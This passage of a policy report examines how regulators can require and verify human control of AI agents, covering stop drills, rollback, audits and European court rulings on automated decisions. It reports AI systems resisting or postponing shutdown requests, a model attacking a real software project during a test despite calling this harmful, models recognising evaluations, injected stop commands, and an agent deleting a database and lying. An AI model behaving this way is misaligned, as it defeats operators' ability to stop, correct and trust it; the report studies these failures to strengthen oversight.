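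A more selective stop would require a company to know more about its users. During the withdrawal, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as an attempt to comply. The AI Kill Switch Act would require firms to be able to suspend a single user, but that doesn't help if a firm can't tell which users an order covers. Lawmakers who want selective stops should specify the categories in advance, such as accounts, countries or types of task, and decide whether each is worth the loss of privacy.

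### Why rollback is the hardest ability to require

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that either kill switches or rollbacks will work well for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down after triggering events that someone must anticipate and specify, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none if the agent has done something irreversible. They call it naive to assume, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

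The opening example is an office vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude. When the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its own offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, a purchase few people would have thought to write a trigger for.

However, the argument about triggers applies mainly to automatic switches. A person can stop a system for a reason that nobody wrote down beforehand, as OpenAI did with the flattering model. An automatic trigger also doesn't have to describe the mistake. A $200 limit on losses would have paused the vending machine whatever it was giving away. Similarly, a cap on trades could have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss without anyone predicting the faulty router. Such limits miss harms that don't show up in a simple count, such as a private file posted in public.

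The argument about rollback is harder to answer. Refusal requires only that something not happen, while rollback requires an earlier state that was good, a way to return to it, and circumstances that haven't changed in the meantime. OpenAI and Replit had saved earlier states, and their problems came to light within days. The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the older the last safe state is and the more good work is lost by returning to it. Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

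This would be expensive for the company with the invoice agent. Suppose a fault enters its records on Monday morning and affects 20 payments before someone finds it on Friday morning. If the company restores Sunday night's records, it loses four days of entries, covering 8,000 payments that the bank has already made. The restored records would show those invoices as unpaid, and the agent might pay them again. To repair the records properly, the company has to restore them, re-enter the 7,980 correct payments and chase the 20 wrong ones. It needs its bank and suppliers to cooperate in chasing those 20, but a rule addressed to the company does not bind them.

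A law that only demanded rollback would therefore be impossible to obey for some actions and dangerously vague for others. A more workable law would require firms to sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone, and forbid the agent from taking permanent ones without a delay or an approval.

### Making actions reversible before they happen

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by designing for reversal. An agent can hold its actions until another program releases them, as with the outbox in the invoice example. Replit's plans included a staging environment, a separate copy of an app for trying changes before they affect the live one. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* also lists a mode in which the agent can only plan.

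A second technique is to use transactions that stay reversible for a while, like the intermediary's 24-hour hold on payments. How much a hold helps depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. Suppose an agent that works around the clock makes r wrong payments an hour. People notice after d hours, need another s hours to stop the agent, and can cancel any payment still within a hold of h hours. The number of wrong payments that get away is

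> r × (d + s − h), or zero if d + s is less than h.

Suppose an AI system makes one wrong payment an hour, and each payment is held for 24 hours before it is sent. If people take 30 hours to notice the problem and another hour to stop the system, seven payments are lost. Stopping the system in a minute instead of an hour would save only one of them, while noticing the problem seven hours sooner would save all seven. If nobody notices for three weeks, the hold saves 24 of the 505 wrong payments.

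Holds also cost money. If the company's 2,000 daily payments average €500, the intermediary always holds about €1 million that suppliers are waiting for. A company could reduce this amount by holding only payments to new or recently changed accounts, but a criminal who learned that older accounts were exempt would try to use one.

Operators can stop an agent from acting, even if it doesn't cooperate, by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Hugging Face relied partly on this against agents it could not switch off. An invoice agent whose bank access has been cancelled can keep running but can't pay anyone, unless it can issue itself new credentials.

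Revoking credentials works only for credentials that somebody knows about. A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that a later review had found the agents used accounts on four other services during the attack. Revocation can also interrupt a task halfway, and it doesn't undo what an agent has already done. It is still a good candidate for a specific legal requirement, because an inspector can cancel an agent's access and check within minutes that its next action fails.

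### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their models because the weights had stayed on computers they controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this ability. As the Marketing AI Institute noted after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI could not have rolled back an open-source model in the same way. It could have published a better version, but anyone with a copy of the old one could have kept using it.

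Hugging Face's investigation of an attack shows why some people value AI models that the developer cannot switch off. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. They reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. GLM-5.2's developer could not have refused those requests or switched off that copy, even under a government order.

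A shutdown requirement can bind a developer only until it publishes the model's weights. After that, a government could order websites to stop offering the weights and cloud companies to stop running them. This would reduce the number of copies but would not remove those on private machines. Lawmakers should therefore treat publishing a model dangerous enough to need an emergency stop as irreversible and require the strongest evidence of safety first, even though keeping such weights private would deprive some defenders of a useful tool.

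### Successful stops rarely make the news

Much of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies involved. On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face announced the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had disclosed exactly when it happened. OpenAI published its full timeline on 26 August. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own report on the models' behaviour the same day, so that part of the account does not rest on OpenAI alone. Accounts of the Replit case rely more on social media posts and interviews, and some still contain errors. Analytics India Magazine's summary, for example, still gives the false impression that Lemkin had no rollback option.

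A larger problem is that firms rarely publish the cases in which a person stopped an AI system in time. Suppose one firm halts 999 of 1,000 misbehaving agents before they do harm, and another halts one of two. Each has one failure, so their public records look the same, although the first firm's controls are far more reliable. Researchers can't use the four known incidents to estimate how often stops or rollbacks work, or whether firms do better under one kind of rule than another. Regulators could start to fix this by requiring firms to record every emergency stop, including the successful ones, with the times of the first warning, the decision and the halt.

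## What tests and audits can establish

Public records of emergencies are too sparse to show how reliable most firms' controls are, so a regulator that wants to know has to check the controls before an emergency. Under a mechanism requirement, an inspector checks that the control exists and operates. Under an outcome requirement, someone has to try to produce the outcome, usually many times. Under a management requirement, the inspector compares a firm's plan with its records, which can show that the firm followed the plan but not that the plan was good.

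### Inspecting a mechanism

An inspector can check the invoice company's 30-minute hold in four ways:

- The written procedure shows that the company intended to have a hold.
- The code shows whether every payment passes through the hold, or whether some skip it.
- The configuration of the live system shows how long the hold really lasts and who can change it. The agent should not be on that list.
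- A demonstration, in which the inspector submits a test invoice and watches it wait, shows that the parts work together.

Checking documents alone misses a lot. At Knight Capital, an inspector would have had to check the configuration to learn that the firm's $2 million limit could not block orders. A demonstration can also mislead. Seven of Knight's eight servers had the right code, so an inspector who tested one at random would probably have missed the one that didn't.

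Even so, a hold is much easier to check than human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of checking them, and lists several for Article 14, on human oversight. One is to check that a firm has defined and documented its oversight arrangements, which an inspector can do from the files. Another is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, and for that the inspector has to watch them do the work.

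### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether a firm complies with Article 14. One is a checklist of the article's requirements, which an auditor ticks off, such as whether the overseer has been trained, knows that people tend to overtrust AI and has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and correctly override bad decisions.

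The invoice company's only reviewer has 14.4 seconds per payment and could still pass all three items on that checklist. Adding items might not help, because an auditor could ask about any number of things, from an overseer's skills to the length of a shift. An experiment would probably expose the problem in a morning, but it requires people who know how to study human behaviour, and its results may not apply to another workplace. The experiment also needs a right answer to compare with, which exists for a forged invoice but not always for the fairness of a hiring decision. Nobody has settled how often a firm should repeat the experiment after updating the system or replacing staff.

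Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. The invoice company would escape the experiment because it would clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to require experiments wherever a missed error could do serious harm. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a firm can argue afterwards that its oversight was the best available. A regulator can prevent this by setting the pass mark before the experiment begins.

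### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test of review is to plant errors. Suppose an inspector plants 50 forged invoices in the agent's work over a month, and the reviewers catch 45. Their catch rate is 90%, but with only 50 forgeries the 95% confidence interval is 78% to 97%. To support a claim that they catch at least 95%, the reviewers would have to catch all 59 of 59 forgeries.

Planted errors can help estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 90% of planted forgeries and find nine real ones, there were probably about ten real forgeries, so they missed about one. This works only if the planted forgeries are as hard to spot as the real ones. An inspector can easily make them too obvious, and criminals keep improving theirs.

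A firm's own records of interventions are cheaper to examine but harder to interpret. Recruiters who overturn 2% of a hiring tool's rankings may be doing an excellent job if 2% are wrong, or a terrible one if 20% are. Experts could help by rechecking a random sample of the rankings that recruiters approved. If they find no mistakes in 200, the true share of mistakes among approved rankings is probably below 1.5%. The records are more useful if the firm defines in advance how overseers decide, which interventions they can make and what they must write down, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends. The inspector can then look for decisions that departed from the plan.

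### How many drills are enough

Suppose a rule requires a stop command to work at least 99% of the time. An inspector gives the command n times and it works every time. If the true failure rate is f and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

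The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 successful drills, the bound is about 1%. If the stop failed more often than that, 300 successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 drills without a failure. The approximation is poor for small numbers of drills, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Successful drills without a failure | How long they take | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
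|---|---|---|
| 1 | One yearly drill | 95% |
| 4 | One a quarter for a year | 53% |
| 12 | One a month for a year | 22% |
| 52 | One a week for a year | 5.6% |
| 300 | One a week for nearly six years | 1% |
| 3,000 | One a week for 58 years | 0.1% |

A yearly drill therefore provides very little evidence about reliability. It's still worth requiring, because a single drill exposes a control that never works, such as one that nobody has connected.

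A program that starts a copy of an agent, stops it and records the result could run 3,000 one-minute drills in 50 hours. It can't test whether the overseer notices an alert at three in the morning, or whether anyone knows who has the authority to act. A regulator could reasonably demand a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of the technical stop and accept about 5% for the whole process, including the human steps.

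A test that allows no failures can also fail firms that meet the requirement. A stop that fails once in 200 attempts is well within the 99% requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 drills without a failure. The regulator could allow one failure in 473 drills, or two in 628, and still support the claim that the stop fails at most 1% of the time. The regulator has to set the number of drills and allowed failures beforehand, or a firm could keep restarting the test until it passes.

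### When 300 drills are worth fewer

The calculation assumes that each drill is an independent sample of the emergencies the rule is meant to cover, which is not true of drills that a firm knows about in advance. Suppose a company's stop fails once in 1,000 attempts during the 40 hours a week when its senior engineers are at work, and once in ten attempts at other times. Announced drills during those 40 hours would suggest a failure rate of 0.1%. But the engineers are away for the other 128 hours of the week, so the failure rate for an emergency at a random time is about 7.6%.

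Similar drills also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 300 drills are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If every repetition of a scenario ends the same way, the inspector has effectively done 30 drills, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. If repetitions are partly alike, with a correlation of 0.5, the 300 drills provide roughly as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%.

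Finally, the drills may leave out some kinds of emergency. If they represent 95% of real emergencies, the stop might still fail every time in the other 5%, even after a perfect record in drills. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and more drills of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%. After 300 ordinary drills, an inspector would learn more from one drill with a network failure, or with three times the usual volume, than from another 300 ordinary ones.

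### Whether models stop when told to

Knowing whether an agent would stop on request is useful even if a firm can revoke the agent's credentials, because the firm is more likely to have to revoke them if the agent ignores requests. *ShutdownMod*, which inserts stop requests into recorded tasks, gives the broadest results so far. The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or check the request's digital signature to confirm that the authorised operator sent the request.

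The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using 50 software repair tasks, 50 command-line tasks and 50 recorded sessions of developers working with an AI. They tested six wordings of the request at ten points in each task or session. The table gives the share of tests in which each model did not comply. The last column covers tests in which the models had no way to check who had sent the request.

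| Model | Software repair | Command line | Recorded sessions | Command line, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

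Most models nearly always stopped when they could verify the request, but none did so in every test. Results on one kind of work were a poor predictor of results on another. For example, Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on the command line as in software repair.

The wording of the stop request also affected compliance. In the recorded sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain requests to stop, but with only 0.3% of requests that said the requesting team had cancelled the task. Qwen ignored or put off 18.2% of the plain requests. Without a signature check, failure rates were highest when the agent was warned that it had nearly used up its budget, at 20.6% in software repair and 31.1% on the command line. Some models seem to have treated that warning as a reason to hurry. A firm that chose the wording for its own drill could make its agent look much more obedient than it is.

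An inspector should also watch what the agent does rather than what it replies. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most non-compliant models carried on working without refusing or postponing. In the recorded sessions, by contrast, about 18% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but selected "postpone".

An agent can also be too ready to stop. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in data the agents were reading, with no signature check available, Gemini obeyed 26 of 32, Grok obeyed 15 and Qwen obeyed none. If an agent stops for anyone, outsiders can interrupt the company's work, so shutdown tests should include requests that the agent ought to ignore.

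The four zeros for recorded sessions each represent 3,000 tests without a failure. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, and if all 60 tests in a session always ended the same way, the bound would be 5.8%. *ShutdownMod* allows for such similarities by resampling whole tasks when it calculates its margins of error, but resampling can't produce a failure that never happened. In software repair without a signature check, Grok passed all 300 tests, so the method gives a range of 0% to 0% for its failure rate. By the 3/n rule, that rate could be as high as 1% even if all 300 tests were independent.

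### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The attempt did no real-world harm. While investigating the incident, UK AISI found that some models recognised its simulations.

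Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the task it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. (With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

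Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap between their answers and their behavior was clear only with some versions of the question. So an auditor can't establish how a model will behave by asking it.

UK AISI found in October 2026 that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. Opus 5.5, which never attacked in the replays, may have behaved better partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust its answers. Newer models do not always behave better in such tests. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, Astra made unauthorised attacks in other simulations more often than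 earlier OpenAI models.

An agent's ability to recognise drills weakens the drill calculation in the same way as repetition does. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of drills and always stops when it does. Only 30 of 300 successful drills are then evidence of how it behaves in real emergencies, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. If it recognises every drill, the inspector learns nothing about its behaviour outside drills. In practice nobody knows what share of drills an agent recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

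A model can also mistake reality for a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly gave bad reasons for believing the real maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same conditions deserves less weight, since the model might behave differently if it believed the situation was real. They also warn that a monitor may miss this kind of misconduct, so auditors should test a firm's monitors as well as its models.

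Inspectors can make an agent less likely to recognize a test by building it from real work. Judges found *ShutdownMod*'s recorded sessions significantly harder to identify as tests than its benchmark tasks. An unannounced drill on a live system would be even harder to identify, but it would interrupt real customers. Another solution is to rely on controls outside the agent's reach, such as the intermediary's 24-hour hold, which an inspector can test even if the agent recognizes the test.

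### Safety cases for AI

Nobody can run 300 drills of a catastrophe, so for such risks developers have begun to write something like the oil industry's safety cases. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for arguing "inability", meaning that a model isn't capable of the harm in question.

In Anthropic's first risk report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can reject one and see what remains. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread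 misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models or the monitoring for this review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

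Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

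This makes the agreement much less reassuring than "an independent reviewer found the risk to be low" suggests. A conclusion that rests on limited capability holds only until the developer trains a more capable model. It is also weak evidence of human control, because a model that can't do much damage is safe even if nobody can correct it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capabilities. In a March review of a later report, METR (2026) gave weight to weeks of use without a major incident, which resembles a run of successful drills under ordinary conditions.

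### What auditors see and what they can publish

METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR drew on extensive private data for this finding, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

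The auditors could publish everything they wrote in October, when they had seen little, but in November they had seen a lot and readers had to take much of it on trust. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but a regulator could see the full evidence in confidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.

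That criticism applies well to a claim such as "severe misalignment is very unlikely", but much less to "the system stops within one minute of a command at least 99% of the time", which an inspector can test with a clock. Precise outcome requirements would give auditors more claims like the second.

### California's law on verification organisations

California has begun to decide who should do this work. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organisations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the measurements for the assessment. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

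When setting its criteria, the agency must consider whether an organisation is free of the audited firm's control. The firm may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report its methods to the agency and the legislature every year. It may redact sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. This redaction rule is sensible, and a similar one would suit auditors' findings about individual companies.

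The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. An earlier version, from 2025, might have given certified developers a defence in court, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A later one would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so it doesn't guarantee a defence.

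This is a reasonable choice while auditing methods are immature, because a full defence would have protected developers based on tests that may prove little. But a voluntary system leaves out the firms that most need an audit. The rule on payment also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the following year, which is how New Zealand's building certifiers came to compete for clients. And applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so one organisation might run hundreds of unannounced shutdown drills while another only reads the written procedure.

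### How well an inspector can verify each ability

The ratings below assume that the inspector has access to the live system.

| Ability | Mechanism requirement | Outcome requirement | Management requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | **Well.** The inspector can find and try the stop button or approval step, but can't tell from this whether anyone will use it in time. | **Well** for ordinary stops, through repeated drills. **Poorly** if the agent might resist or recognise the drill. | **Partly.** Records show whether the firm held its planned drills and fixed what failed. |
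| Review | **Poorly.** A reviewer's name in a log doesn't show that the reviewer examined anything. | **Partly.** Planted errors and rechecked samples measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, but only mistakes that someone knows how to plant or recognise. | **Partly.** Records show training, staffing and time per case, but not attention. |
| Correction | **Partly.** The inspector can try the control for changing a decision, but its presence doesn't show that the change will last. | **Well** for a single decision. **Poorly** for the system's later behaviour, because the fault may return in a situation that nobody tested. | **Partly.** Records show whether the firm traced a fault and checked for it again. |
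| Rollback | **Well** for saved copies and payment holds, if the inspector restores a copy and cancels a held payment. | **Well** for restoring a system or recovering a test payment. **Not at all** for permanent effects, such as a disclosed secret. | **Partly.** The inspector can check whether the firm has listed its agent's irreversible actions, but the list may be incomplete. |

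## What courts and regulators have decided

An inspector can arrange a test in advance, but a court usually has to work out from a firm's records whether a person was really in control months or years earlier. European judges and regulators have done this under data protection law. Their decisions show what happens when authorities try to enforce an outcome requirement.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A refused loan or a closed driver's account can qualify. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the firm must generally let the person obtain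 human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces these rights from the British version of the regulation.

The word "solely" makes it a legal question whether human involvement is real, because a firm could otherwise escape the article by paying someone to click "approve". EU regulators' guidance, which ministers quoted to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, requires oversight to be meaningful and not merely symbolic. It does not specify how long a review should take or what the reviewer should write down.

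### Two courts and one fraud team

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. Four drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that a specialised team investigated each signal from the software, using internal protocols and the team's own experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

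The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

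Uber described essentially the same procedure to both courts. The district court relied on the description, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the team had really examined the cases.

The drivers won information about the decisions because that was what they had asked for. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused three of their four requests, and that its need to protect trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*).

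In a linked case, the district court found in 2021 that software at Ola, another ride-hailing company, deducted money from drivers' pay without human involvement, and ordered the company to explain the logic. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, the drivers also sought their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and information about how Ola allocated rides. The appeal court treated assigning rides and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions too, so human review of the final step doesn't stop the earlier steps from counting as automated.

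### Who has to prove that the review was real

Drivers in Amsterdam can't see what Uber's fraud team in Kraków does, and Uber held the protocols, the case files and the record of how often its staff disagreed with the software. If the drivers had to prove that the human review was not meaningful, they would nearly always lose.

Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever makes a claim to prove it, but the GDPR requires a firm to be able to show that it complies. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, raise the question of whether the Uber appeal ruling partly reversed the burden of proof, but do not answer it. In practice, the ruling fairly clearly means that a firm relying on human review needs evidence of that review, and a description of the procedure may not be enough.

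A law on AI oversight could state this directly and specify what evidence to keep, such as what each reviewer opened, how long they spent and why they agreed. The EU has taken a similar step for defective products. Its new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, include duties to disclose evidence (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). They also let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, though the firm can rebut the presumption.

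### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Banks use the scores but make the lending decisions themselves. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that automatically calculating a probability is itself an automated decision if the outcome of an application depends mainly on that probability, even if a person makes the final decision. A Dutch government letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Senate, summarises the ruling this way. The judges relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. They also reasoned that if only the bank's step counted, the applicant would get no explanation, because the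 bank didn't know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Amsterdam appeal court had looked for signs that people did some work, while the Court of Justice looked at how much their work could change the outcome. A loan officer might read every file carefully and still fail the Court of Justice's test if a low score always led to a refusal. The judgment also means that a developer whose hiring tool scores applicants could be the one making the decision, if employers nearly always follow the scores.

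The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted in advice from October 2024 that public bodies may use automated risk assessment to select cases for human review without a specific law authorizing it, provided that a person then judges each case meaningfully. The body must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess that risk periodically.

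The authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), notes that a civil servant might once have assessed a family's finances in a conversation at their home, while today both sides rely on an online form. If the form leaves out what makes the family's situation unusual, a reviewer who sees only the form can't correct the result. The draft therefore recommends giving assessors flexibility to respond to complex cases.

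### The fine for having no reviewer at all

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, Uber had, without human intervention, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the maximum legal fine at roughly €1.78 billion, or 4% of Uber's worldwide turnover.

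Uber disputes the facts and is appealing. It told Reuters that suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

If the authority is right that no human review took place, this was an easy case under Article 22, because nobody had to judge the quality of a review. The sanction is much larger than anything in the Amsterdam litigation, but the decision gives less guidance to a firm with a hurried reviewer.

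Enforcement was also slow. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine came six years later. A missing reviewer can go unnoticed for years, as the rot in New Zealand's buildings did. The fine itself doesn't compensate drivers for lost income, though a Swiss digital rights group plans a class action seeking compensation.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

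Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with rules that have applied since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now generally let software reject applicants without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

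In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while someone is making the decision, so it is a form of review. Intervention happens afterwards, at the affected person's request, and can lead to correction.

Human involvement is meaningful only if a person can influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO applied this test to recruitment, drawing on evidence from 30 employers. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated. In its worked example, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and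 is trained to review all the scores, but reviews the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated.

The manager had the access, the power and the training, so the ICO's conclusion depended on how the manager treated each candidate. Suppose the recruiter with 2,000 applications and a 40-hour week spends ten minutes on each of 200 green candidates. That takes more than 33 hours, leaving about 13 seconds for each of the other 1,800. The employer could show a regulator 200 excellent reviews and still owe the legal safeguards to most of the people it rejected.

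### Vague duties and precise ones

As regulatory theory predicts, firms can struggle to tell what counts as "meaningful" human review. Two Amsterdam courts disagreed, two years apart, about the same Uber fraud team, and a firm designing its own review in 2021 could reasonably have copied Uber's. Large fines also lead to further litigation. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found firms had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

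A precise duty would have been easier for Uber to meet. If the law had said that two employees must agree before a firm closes an account, Uber's stated procedure would have complied, and the judges would have had no reason to ask whether those employees had investigated anything. Similarly, two people could satisfy the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match without investigating the match.

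British ministers can now choose between the two approaches case by case. Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets them make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in cases they describe. They could create a safe harbour, for instance by declaring that 30 seconds with an application is enough. Employers would welcome the certainty, but some recruiters would wait 30 seconds and reject the application without reading it. It would be safer to use the power mainly to list arrangements that never count, such as rejecting people whose applications nobody has opened. Firms would get some certainty, but avoiding the listed arrangements would not guarantee that they complied.

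The EU may weaken its test for automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when firms may use them. According to PPC Land, the proposed text would allow a firm to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

### What Article 22 does not reach

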